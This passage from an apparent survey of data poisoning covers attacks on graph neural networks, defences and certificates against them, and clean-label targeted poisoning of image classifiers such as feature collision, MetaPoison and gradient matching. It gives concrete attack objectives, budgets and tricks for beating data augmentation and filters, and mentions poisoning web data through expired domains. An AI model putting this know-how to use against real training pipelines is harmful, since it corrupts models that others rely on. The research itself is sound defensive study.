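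The retraining version is simple because the attacker maximizes the same loss that the victim minimizes, summed over the same nodes. In the hypergradient, the term through the weights contains the factor ∂L_attack/∂θ. If L_attack and L_train are the same function, this factor is zero once training has reached its optimum, so the attacker does not need to unroll training. But a real victim trains on the labelled nodes while the attacker wants errors on the others, so the factor is not zero. When Zügner and Günnemann tested weights trained on the clean graph on a poisoned graph, they found that nearly all the damage came through the weights.

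This may be why the alternating method did badly in later tests. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) report that it is weaker than choosing edge changes against a fixed network and then letting the victim retrain on the changed graph. They also combined Xu and colleagues' probabilities with gradients taken through unrolled training, as in Metattack. The resulting attack, Meta-PGD, was often stronger than Metattack.

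### Graphs with millions of nodes

PGD still needs a probability for every pair of nodes. Storing a graph as a list of its edges takes little memory, but an attacker who wants to add edges also needs gradients for the pairs that have none. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, give these sizes:

| graph | nodes | full matrix | list of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
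| Cora-ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| arXiv citations | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| products bought together | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |

An attack needs several times the memory of the matrix itself, about 20 gigabytes for PubMed.

Geisler and colleagues addressed this by considering only a random sample of node pairs at a time. The attacker takes gradient steps for the pairs in the sample, then keeps those whose flip probability is still above zero and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half remain, the attacker also drops those with the lowest probabilities, so that at least half the sample is new each round. After a set number of rounds, the attacker stops resampling and fine-tunes the probabilities. Memory use depends on the size of the sample, which only has to be larger than the budget. Most pairs in a large graph never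 enter a sample, but the attacker only needs to find enough harmful pairs, and there are many of them.

On Cora-ML, changing 10% of the edges in this way lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while PGD on the full matrix lowered it to 66.2%. On the product network, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges. Training the victim model and running the attack on the arXiv graph took less than two minutes in total.

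Most of these experiments concern evasion. To test poisoning, Geisler and colleagues used a trained network to choose edge flips around a single target node, then retrained the network on the changed graph. When the attacker could flip a quarter as many edges as the target node had, the attack caused errors on 82% of targets in the arXiv graph, compared with 52% for an earlier attack that searched only the target's surroundings. On Cora-ML, the two attacks performed about equally at this budget.

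*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) combined the sampling with gradients taken through training, as in Meta-PGD. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapted it to multigraphs, in which several edges can connect the same two nodes, such as multiple transfers between two bank accounts. In this version, the attacker samples both the edges to rewire and the nodes they could be moved to.

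Geisler and colleagues also found that Metattack and many other attacks on whole graphs maximise the wrong quantity, the average cross-entropy. A node's cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In a two-class problem, lowering that probability from 0.01 to 0.001 at one node adds 2.3 to its cross-entropy but changes no prediction, because the node was already misclassified. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 at another node adds only 0.2 but causes a new error. An attacker with a small budget and a large graph can therefore use most of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified. On PubMed, a greedy attack lowered accuracy by twice as much when its loss counted only correctly classified nodes.

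### Errors in the gradient

In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) looked for the sources of error in Metattack's gradients and tried to reduce each one.

One source of error is that a flip changes an edge by a whole unit. Liu and colleagues' attack, AtkSE, first picks the 64 most promising node pairs by their ordinary gradients, then averages each pair's gradient over five edge values from 0.2 to 1. In the earlier example of averaged features, the ordinary gradient predicts a change of −2 for a node with no other neighbours. The five-point average predicts −0.86, and the true change is −1. AtkSE does not retrain the network at each value, so it improves the estimate of the edge's direct effect much more than the estimate of its effect on the weights.

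The surrogate's random starting weights cause a second error. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients for two edges. The first edge had the higher average, about 0.007 against 0.004, and attacking it did more damage. But the two distributions overlapped, so a single training run could rank the edges wrongly. Averaging over many runs would be slow. AtkSE instead adds 0.8 times the accumulated gradient from previous rounds to the current gradient, which takes no extra training because the graph changes by only one edge per round. To reduce noise from the node features, it also averages the gradient over five copies of the graph with slightly perturbed features.

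At a 5% budget, AtkSE lowered a graph convolutional network's accuracy to 73.7% on Cora and 71.5% on PolBlogs, compared with 75.8% on both graphs for Metattack. Its advantage on Citeseer was 0.9 points, and it did worse than Metattack against another type of network on PolBlogs. Across eight combinations of graph and victim, AtkSE lowered accuracy by an average of about 1.3 percentage points more than Metattack. Gradient errors do affect the attack, then, but removing these three changed the results less than the choice of graph did.

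### Filters for suspicious edges

Metattack and Nettack mostly add edges between nodes with different features. Jaccard-GCN, an early defence, therefore deletes every edge between nodes whose features have a Jaccard similarity below a threshold before training. For two papers, this similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that appear in either. Two papers with 20 words each and two in common have a similarity of 2/38, or about 0.05.

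Another defence, SVD-GCN, is based on the observation that Nettack mainly changes the smaller singular values of the adjacency matrix, which describe fine detail, and barely affects the larger ones, which describe large groups of connected nodes. SVD-GCN therefore rebuilds the matrix from only the largest singular values and their vectors, and trains on the result. DeepWalk in effect approximates its own matrix in the same way.

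Pro-GNN learns a new graph while it trains the network, alternating between updates to the weights and the edges. The loss for the edges is lower for graphs that stay close to the original, have few edges and a low-rank adjacency matrix, and link nodes with similar features. *GNNGuard* (2020) moved the filtering inside the network, which compares nodes at every layer and gives less weight to edges between dissimilar ones. The paper claimed that this protects any graph neural network against both targeted and indiscriminate poisoning, with no loss of accuracy.

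Some defences try to limit the effect of bad edges without identifying them. Geisler and colleagues replaced the average over a node's neighbours with a "soft median", a weighted average in which a neighbour counts for less the further it lies from the median. If fewer than half of the neighbours are adversarial, they cannot move this average arbitrarily far. Xu and colleagues trained a network against their own attack, which lowered its error under that attack on Cora from 28.0% to 22.0% and left its error on the clean graph at 18%. But this training starts from a clean graph, which the victim of a poisoning attack does not have.

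### Attacks designed for each defence

The evidence for most of these defences came from attacks computed against an undefended network. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiment, chose seven, usually the most cited in their categories. The seven included Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard and the soft median. They then designed attacks against each one, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the defence.

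Filters had the same weakness as those that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang broke in 2018, because an attacker can limit the search to changes that the filter accepts. Against Jaccard-GCN, the attacker considers only pairs of nodes with enough words in common. A first working attack took about half an hour to write.

SVD-GCN took three days. Gradient-free attacks such as Nettack waste their budget on edges that the defence removes, and gradients through the rebuilt matrix are too unstable to use. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the rebuilding step with an approximation:

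rebuilt(A + ΔA) ≈ rebuilt(A) + W ∘ ΔA

Here ΔA contains the attacker's changes. Each change is multiplied by its entry in W, which measures how well that edge fits the graph's strongest patterns. Edges that fit survive the filter. Many of the effective edges led to nodes that already had many neighbours.

Attacking the Pro-GNN defence required several workarounds. The attack omitted a term of the defence's loss that slowed training and had no usable gradient, and it started from a poisoned graph that had worked against an undefended network. In attacks computed on a fixed model, edges chosen for one set of random starting weights failed on another, so the attacker switched between several trained models. The final test used the complete defence in every case.

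The tests covered poisoning and evasion, and attacks on whole graphs and on single nodes. For whole graphs, Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised accuracy over all attack budgets up to the point where a network that ignores the edges would do better. Across all settings, attacks designed for each defence lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average compared with the usual attacks. Under the strongest attacks on whole graphs, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora-ML brought SVD-GCN's accuracy below 24%. Only the soft median and GRAND, which trains on randomly altered copies of the features, kept an advantage in some settings, and GRAND's was much clearer on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

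Mujkanovic and colleagues tested defences against attackers who know the model, the data and the defence, which few real attackers would. They used two small citation networks because most of the defences could not handle larger graphs. For poisoning single nodes, they only reused edges found by evasion attacks, so those results may still overstate robustness. Metattack and Meta-PGD were the strongest attacks for poisoning whole graphs.

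The most effective edge changes also depend on the defence. Attacks on undefended networks mostly add edges, but deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median. An attacker who cannot link dissimilar nodes can therefore still do harm in other ways.

Defences still start from the observation that most attacks exploit nodes with few neighbours or with neighbours unlike themselves. In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector of bad edges on one large graph and adapt it to others. The detector is designed to focus on these vulnerable nodes. Unlike most earlier work, their evaluation includes an attacker who knows the detector.

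### Networks with features from language models

Most of the tests so far described papers by the words they contain. Many newer graph networks use a language model to turn each node's text into a list of numbers. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, combined eight such sources of features with three kinds of graph network and poisoned the graphs with six attacks, including Metattack. These are accuracies of a graph convolutional network after Metattack changed 20% of the edges, in per cent, with the share of the original accuracy lost in brackets:

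| features | Cora | PubMed | products (sample) | 2023 arXiv papers (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple word statistics | 74.6 (7.9) | 74.1 (14.0) | 63.8 (3.3) | 51.0 (11.6) |
| TAPE | 78.0 (4.6) | 84.9 (8.8) | 84.3 (1.8) | 71.3 (4.2) |
| E5-Large | 80.6 (4.5) | 84.7 (9.0) | 83.2 (2.0) | 70.0 (4.2) |
| LLaMA-2 | 77.4 (5.2) | 73.1 (16.9) | 81.8 (2.3) | 64.8 (9.4) |

TAPE has GPT-3.5 write explanations of each text, and a smaller language model converts them into numerical features. The other two models process the text directly. Language models usually helped, although LLaMA-2's features did worse than word statistics on PubMed. The advantage also held on the last graph, whose 2023 papers are newer than many of the models, which suggests the models had not simply seen the answers. Much of that advantage existed before the attack, since TAPE was already about 17 points ahead on the clean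 graph and the attack widened the gap to 20.

Better features plausibly make a network depend less on its edges, but the table's evidence is limited in two ways. The attacks were not designed for networks with these features, and Mujkanovic and colleagues' results suggest that an attack designed for them would do more damage. Metattack was also unusually weak here. With simple features on Cora, it lowered accuracy from 81% to 74.6%, whereas in Jin and colleagues' runs the same budget lowered it from 83.1% to 48.7%. Features that withstand the weaker attack might not withstand the stronger one. Ma and colleagues also found that changing the edges and texts together did more harm than changing either alone.

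### Proofs for infinitely wide networks

An attacker can also poison the labels of a graph's training nodes. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) report in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* that several such attacks make the nested problem manageable by replacing the graph network with a linear model or a kernel. Their defence looks for labelled nodes that are inconsistent with their neighbours, changes their labels to the most damaging alternatives, and trains on the result. This can also repair poisoned labels. With only two classes, for example, changing a poisoned label restores the true one.

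Defenders can use the kernel to prove things. As a neural network's layers become wider, each weight needs to move less during training, and the network's output becomes almost linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the starting value and ∇f contains the derivatives with respect to the weights. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are these derivatives. The product of the derivatives at two nodes i and j is the neural tangent kernel, K_ij. In the limit of infinite width it does not change during training or depend on the random starting weights, and for a graph network it can be calculated from the edges and node features.

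Fitting a linear model with the hinge loss and a penalty on large changes in the weights is the training problem of a support vector machine. For labels of +1 and −1, the trained network's score for node i is

fᵢ = Σ yⱼ αⱼ K_ij

where j runs over the labelled nodes. The optimum again sorts the labelled nodes into the reserve, margin and error groups from the 2012 attack.

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can express the choice of group with two switches for each labelled node, u and v, both 0 or 1:

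Cv ≤ α ≤ C(1 − u)

−Mv ≤ yf − 1 ≤ Mu

M is any number large enough not to restrict the scores. Setting u = 1 forces α to 0 and puts the node in reserve, while setting v = 1 forces α to C and puts it in error. If both are 0, the node is on the margin. The attacker's decision to flip a label is another switch. It is multiplied by α and f, but linear inequalities can represent the product of a switch and a bounded number exactly. The defender then limits the number of flips and computes the lowest score the attacker can give a test node that the clean model classifies as positive. If this score is above zero, no allowed set of flips can change the prediction.

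In a small example, three nodes with identical features and neighbourhoods are all labelled +1, with C = 1 and every K_ij = 1. A test node with the same features gets a score of 1. The score is still 1 after one label flip but becomes −1 after two, so the certificate covers one flip.

Poisoning labels keeps the program linear because labels do not enter the kernel. Poisoning features or edges changes the kernel, which produces products of two unknown continuous numbers. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to certify networks against poisoned node features, and Sabanayagam and colleagues extended it to labels in the same year. The result for labels is exact for the infinitely wide network, but a network of ordinary width may behave differently. The program is also hard to solve. Gosch, Chen and colleagues write in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and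 Structure Poisoning* (2026) that the method is practical only for two classes and 20 to 40 labels, with an upper limit of 100 to 200 training labels.

### Certificates from divided graphs

Gosch, Chen and colleagues instead developed a graph version of the defence in which models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each prediction. A fixed calculation assigns each label to a part based on its node's features, and each edge based on the features of the two nodes it joins. The attacker cannot change these features, so adding or deleting one label or edge, or changing one label, affects only one model. With k parts, the method can guarantee a prediction against at most k/2 changes, so strong guarantees need many parts.

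Splitting the training data into parts works well for images. With the 50,000-image CIFAR-10 training set split into 1,000 parts, half of the test images are correctly classified and certified against 392 label flips. Graphs do not have enough data to divide this way. If 40% of Cora-ML's nodes have labels and the data is split into 281 parts, each part has four labels on average, fewer than the dataset's seven classes. Even with 80 parts, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single network trained on all the data.

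Dividing the edges fails in a different way, because above about 50 parts almost no node in any part still has a neighbour, and the network can use only the node's own features. A network that ignores edges is immune to changes in them, so a certificate for edges is useful only if its accuracy is higher than that network's. Simple division already failed this test at about 30 parts. Gosch and colleagues found the same fault in another group's partition certificate for graphs, published in 2025.

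Their remedy is to generate the missing data separately within each part. When the labels are divided, they spread each part's few labels along the edges to nearby nodes, train a network on the enlarged set, and add that network's most confident predictions as further labels. When the edges are divided, they train a first network on each part and link the nodes that it most confidently puts in the same class. The new edges often outnumber those of the original graph. No part uses another's divided data, so one poisoned item still affects only one vote. These additions brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80% in most cases.

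On a two-class version of Cora-ML, the partition method certified about as many predictions as the kernel method. The figures are the percentages of test nodes that were both correct and certified:

| labels the attacker may flip | partition method | kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 68.7 ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2 ± 1.4 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

With the 20 to 40 labels that the kernel method can handle, 5% is one or two flips. The partition method also works with more classes and larger graphs, and it certifies networks of ordinary width. In the standard test on Cora-ML, it divides 843 labels into 80 parts, so it can certify predictions against at most 40 flips, or just under 5% of the labels. For edges it uses 800 parts, so the maximum is 400 changes, almost exactly the 5% budget of Metattack's main experiments. A prediction reaches the maximum only if every model agrees, and most predictions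 have much smaller guarantees.

The certificates for edges can add little on some of these graphs, because a network that ignores edges was nearly as accurate as the ordinary graph convolutional network, or more accurate. The network that ignores edges reached 74.0% on Cora-ML, against 78.8% for the graph convolutional network, and 70.4% on Citeseer, against 67.5%. The graph convolutional network had a larger advantage on PubMed, with 83.7% against 73.1%.

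The method also depends on homophily, because it generates labels and edges on the assumption that neighbours share a class. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class and worked well when more than 70% did; the figure for Cora is 81%. On the smaller graphs, the method could barely protect labels and edges together, since only about ten parts were feasible and few predictions could be certified against even one change. Generating edges takes too much computation for the arXiv graph, although the certificate for labels works there.

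It is unknown how conservative the guarantees are. Gosch and colleagues poisoned Cora-ML and the accuracy of the 800 voting models hardly changed, but Meta-PGD had chosen the poisoned edges to attack a single network. To solve the nested problem for the voting models, an attacker would have to account for how the edges are divided and differentiate through the training of hundreds of networks, and nobody has yet built such an attack.

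## Targeted poisoning of image classifiers, 2018 to 2025

After 2017, most attacks on image classifiers tried to change the prediction for one chosen image, the target, rather than raise the network's overall error. They used altered training images that kept their correct labels, so the attacker needed no control over the labelling. It may be enough to put the altered images on the web and wait for someone to collect them. The victim also has little reason to suspect an attack, because accuracy on other images hardly changes.

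### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a shortcut that avoids the nested problem. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify a particular picture of a fish, t, as a dog. The attacker takes a picture of a dog, b, and looks for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) denotes the features of x, the numbers the network passes to its last layer. The first term makes the features of x match those of the fish, and the second keeps x looking like the original dog, so a person labels it as a dog. When the victim trains the last layer, the boundary must put x on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its features are almost the same.

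If the victim trains only the last layer, f is fixed, and the attacker does not have to predict the trained weights. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog and fish task in which Koh and Liang had flipped 57% of predictions by altering one training image. Adding one poison image to 1,800 clean ones succeeded in all 1,099 attempts, each with a different target. Accuracy on the other test images fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The task suited the attack because the last layer's 2,048 weights were enough to fit every training image, including the poison.

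The shortcut fails when the victim trains every layer, because f then changes too. Shafahi and colleagues tracked one poisoned frog image while retraining a small network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Before retraining, the frog image had nearly the same features as the target, an airplane image. Retraining adjusted the early layers until the frog image's features again resembled those of other frogs, while the target's features stayed close to those of other airplanes. The attack exploits flaws in f, and training on the poison corrects them. Feature collision does not account for this effect of the poison on the network.

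Shafahi and colleagues recovered part of the effect by blending a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of 50 different poison images. This made the network classify birds as dogs in about 60% of trials. However, the victim started from the same trained weights that the attacker had used. If a victim starts from random weights instead, the attacker does not know which features to match.

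Later versions surround the target with several poisons. In the convex polytope attack, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that the target often ended up near the edge of the region surrounded by the poisons, where the attack tended to fail. The attack's successor, Bullseye Polytope, places the target at the centre.

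### MetaPoison

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) returned to the nested problem. The attacker minimises an adversarial loss, L_adv, which is low when the trained network gives the target the label the attacker wants. The attack unrolls only two training steps and then differentiates L_adv with respect to the poison images. Huang and colleagues report that the back-gradient attack of 2017 unrolled 60 to 200 steps.

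Looking ahead two training steps gives little information about where training will end, so the attacker does this from many points in training. MetaPoison uses 24 networks, each at a different epoch, or pass through the training data. In each of 60 rounds, the attacker averages the adversarial loss over all 24 networks, updates the poison using the gradient of that average, and then trains every network for one more epoch. A network that reaches the last epoch restarts from new random weights. The poison therefore has to steer training toward the attacker's goal at any stage and from any initial weights.

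Huang and colleagues argue that an exact gradient through one long training run would fit the poison to that run, while the victim will train with different random starting weights and a different order of images. Under mild conditions, the error from differentiating through only a few training steps shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows. In the one-parameter example from the section on unrolling, the last two steps account for 51% of the full derivative and give the correct sign.

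Huang and colleagues' tests support using many networks and restarting them from random weights, but they do not show that longer unrolling does harm. Poison made with a single network was ineffective, and success rose with the number of networks up to about 24. Without the restarts, success fell from 60% to 51%. One unrolling step was clearly too few, two to nine worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better. With 24 networks in use, stopping at two steps mainly saves computation.

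To keep the images inconspicuous, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may also replace each colour throughout an image with a similar one, changing its colour coordinates by at most 0.04.

### From fine-tuning to training from scratch

MetaPoison first repeated Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, in which the victim retrains all layers of an already trained network. It reached 100% success with about 25 poison images out of 50,000, without blending the target image into them. The poisons did not have the same features as the target, so the attack does not work by feature collision.

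Huang and colleagues then attacked networks trained from scratch, which no clean-label attack had done before. For each pair of classes, they chose ten targets and trained six victims per target. With 1% poison, the attack succeeded in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the classes and network type, while feature collision never succeeded. Poison made on ResNet20, a 20-layer network, worked on two other architectures more than 70% of the time.

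They also uploaded poisoned data to Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing the model's architecture or training settings. When 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded.

A deep network that resists indiscriminate poisoning fairly well can still be easy to mislead about a single image. The 2017 attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues, which tried to raise the error on all test images, hardly affected a convolutional network when about 1% of its training images were poisoned. MetaPoison, by contrast, needs to change the prediction for only one image. When Huang and colleagues used it to raise the overall error, it added only a few percentage points. They suggest that an objective covering many images places more constraints on the poison.

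The poison gradually changes how the model classifies the target image. In one experiment, optimising the poison reduced the average adversarial loss two training steps ahead from about 9 to about 4. The attack succeeds only when this loss is below zero, so no single batch of poisoned images changed the prediction, but thousands of small shifts in the same direction could.

Working with the nested problem also lets the attacker change the goal by replacing L_adv. Feature collision can only pull the target into the class of the poison images. With MetaPoison, the attacker can alter images of birds so that the classifier no longer recognises a different bird as a bird, much as someone might upload altered photographs of themselves to avoid later identification. With 10% poison, this attack succeeded for 100% of the bird targets and 95% of the airplane targets.

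### Gradient matching

MetaPoison is slow because each update involves 24 networks and both clean and poisoned data. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that it takes as much computation on CIFAR-10 as nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. Their own attack, gradient matching, needs one trained network and does not unroll any training steps.

If the attacker could insert the target itself with the wrong label, ordinary training would teach the network that label. Gradient matching imitates the effect of this mislabelled image with correctly labelled ones. Let h be the gradient of the adversarial loss, and let g be the gradient the victim follows in training. A training step of size η changes the adversarial loss by approximately

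−η g · h

so the loss falls whenever g and h point in broadly the same direction. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and alters the poison images to minimise

1 − (g_p · h) / (‖g_p‖ ‖h‖)

where g_p is the sum of the poison images' gradients. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 1 when they point the same way.

This has a close connection to feature collision. Consider only the last layer of a two-class network, trained as logistic regression. The gradient of an image x with the attacker's label is proportional to a·(f(x), 1), where a is the probability of the wrong label and the 1 corresponds to the offset. The gradients match in direction exactly when

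Σ aᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ aᵢ = f(t)

This is feature collision for one poison and the condition behind the convex polytope attack for several. Gradient matching also includes the weights of all the earlier layers, so it accounts for the change in f caused by training on the poison.

Of the nested problem, gradient matching keeps the attacker's goal and the fact that the victim learns by following gradients. It drops the prediction of where training will lead. Geiping and colleagues prove that the adversarial loss falls at every step if

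η M ‖g‖ < ‖h‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between g and h, and M limits how quickly h can change. (The theorem in the main text has the ratio of the two gradients upside down, but the proof has it right.) If the gradients also stay aligned from some point in training onwards, the network approaches a point where h is zero. This need not be a point where the attack has succeeded.

The assumption that the alignment lasts is strong, since the attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues therefore measured the alignment while training an 18-layer network, ResNet-18. It stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but on clean data it was positive only at first, and ordinary training then worked against the attacker.

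Victims often crop and flip their training images at random, which can disrupt the attacker's pixel changes. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned, this reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker applied similar random crops and flips while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91%.

Geiping and colleagues compared four attacks on networks trained from scratch, again with 1% poison. These are the success rates in per cent:

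| attack | six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| gradient matching | 86 | 90 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79 | 4 |
| feature collision | 53 | 1 |
| MetaPoison | 35 | 43 |

In this test, feature collision succeeded against only the shallower of the networks trained from scratch. The test allowed every attack except MetaPoison to change pixel values by up to 32, four times the limit in Huang and colleagues' experiments. MetaPoison was limited to 16.

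### Half the Labradors in ImageNet

Gradient matching was the first attack of this kind to work on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With 0.05% poison and pixel changes of at most 8, it succeeded against 80% of newly trained ResNet-18 networks. This rate is a rough estimate because Geiping and colleagues trained one victim network for each of ten targets. They computed the poison in less than four hours on graphics processors and estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days.

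The budget is also larger than its share of the whole dataset suggests, because all the poison images come from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. To get a picture of an otter classified as a Labrador retriever, for example, the attacker poisons only Labrador images. One class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so a budget of 0.05% covers about half of the Labrador images. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1% covers a tenth of one class.

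In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) estimated how much of a class one attacker might supply. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The most common source supplied 5 to 14 images per class. An attacker who supplied a tenth of one ImageNet class would control only 0.01% of the data, a fifth of the budget above. Attackers may have other ways to poison automatically assembled collections. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, earlier research showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains, which would be 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million.

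In a test on Google Cloud AutoML with ImageNet data, gradient matching made the attacker's label the top prediction in one of five runs and put it among the top five predictions in all five. The test used one target, twice the share of poison, and pixel changes of up to 32.

Filtering did little to stop the attack. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, where 2,000 of the 5,000 images in a class were poisoned, a filter that removed the 500 most unusual images caught 248 of the poisons, whereas removing 500 at random would have caught about 200. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of any single example, worked better, but reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

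### A common benchmark

Published success rates were hard to compare because every attack had its own test conditions. Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced the original tests as closely as they could, with random targets and 100 trials each, and then changed one condition at a time. These are the success rates in per cent:

| change to the original test | feature collision | convex polytope |
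|---|---|---|
| none | 92 | 88 |
| standard optimiser, images randomly cropped and flipped | 51 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 |
| pixel changes limited to 8 | 7 | 80 |
| features learned from a different data set | 16 | 100 |
| victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 |
| target image mirrored | 7 | 40 |

(The convex polytope attack had used ResNet-18 from the start.) Even mirroring the image defeated most attacks. This matters in the physical world, where an attacker who wants a camera to misclassify a particular car does not know exactly which picture the camera will take.

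The share of poisoned data is also a poor measure of the attacker's budget, because which attack works better at a given share can depend on the size of the training set. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1% and increased the training set from 500 to 50,000 images, the convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%.

They then proposed standard tests, which limit the change to each pixel value to 8 out of 255. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker may alter 500 images and knows only one of the three architectures the victim might use. Gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials, and no other attack exceeded 3%. It succeeded in 45% of trials when the victim used the architecture the attacker knew, but in only 8% when the victim used VGG11, an older design. Geiping and colleagues later raised the success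 rate on VGG11 to 35% by making the poison with networks of all three types, which assumes that the attacker can guess which architectures the victim might use.

On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%. Each attack had 25 trials, so the gap is only three successes, too few to establish which attack is better. Bullseye Polytope's result does show that an attack based on feature collision can sometimes work against a model trained from scratch. The benchmark did not include MetaPoison.

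### Why some targets are easier to poison

An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. Shafahi and colleagues had already found that attacks succeeded on 70% of airplanes the network recognised with little confidence, compared with 53% of random ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied these differences systematically in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026, first released in September 2025). They used gradient matching with 1% poison to push 100 airplanes into each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, and trained eight victim models for each of the 900 pairs of airplane and class. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded every time for 59% of the pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

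Xu and colleagues wanted to predict these differences without running any attack. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions for an image throughout clean training. On CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. An image has an EPA close to 1 if networks classify it correctly early and consistently.

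The experiment ran 72,000 attacks on the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. Attacks on airplane images succeeded 47% of the time when EPA was high and 94% when it was low. The trained network's confidence could not replace EPA in predicting which images were easy to poison. In one test, airplane images with lower EPA were far easier to poison even though the network was almost certain of their correct class.

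Part of this gap arises because a network trained on clean data may already give a low-EPA image the label the attacker wants. The attack then counts as a success even if the poison has no effect. This happened for 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and label. Xu and colleagues excluded these 1,135 from a later analysis, but apparently not from the comparison above.

EPA also predicts attack success less well for ordinary targets than for extreme ones. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for Bullseye Polytope, at −0.51.

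In another test, raising the share of poison from 1% to 5% increased success on high-EPA images, the harder targets, only from 64% to 73%. Attacks on low-EPA images still succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% poison.

EPA ignores which wrong label the attacker wants, so Xu and colleagues added a measure that depends on it, the poisoning distance:

δ = the smallest η for which a network with weights θ − η h gives the target the attacker's label

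Here θ contains the weights of a cleanly trained network, and h is again the gradient for the target with the wrong label. The distance is therefore the size of the single training step on the mislabelled target that would change its prediction, and gradient matching is designed to imitate steps in this direction. Computing δ for all nine wrong labels takes about a second. For deer, the average distance was 0.123 for the hardest label, where the attack succeeded 86% of the time, and 0.092 for the easiest, where it succeeded 99% of the time. But for horses, the measure ranked the hardest and easiest labels in the wrong order.

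Another measure estimates the smallest share of poison that could keep the network at the altered weights. Training on the clean data pulls the weights back, and the poison has to cancel that pull, as in Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's attack with decoy parameters. For most classes, the estimate was higher for the harder label, but it varied widely between images.

Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers test attacks on high-EPA images and that defenders give extra protection to low-EPA ones. But EPA did not reliably predict attack success on TinyImageNet. For one choice of labels, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of attempts against high-EPA images and only 25% against low-EPA ones, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and predictions fluctuate too much during training for EPA to be informative.

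## Lowering the overall accuracy of deep networks, 2021 to 2026

MetaPoison could change how a deep network classified one chosen image, but it raised the network's overall error by only a few percentage points. Other attacks have cut the accuracy of similar networks from over 90% to below 35%. Most of this difference comes from how much of the training data the attacker controls. In one setting, the attacker slightly alters every training image, so the victim trains on nothing but poison:

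θ* = the θ that minimises L(poison, θ)

In the other, the attacker adds a small share of poison to data that otherwise stay clean:

θ* = the θ that minimises L(clean + poison, θ)

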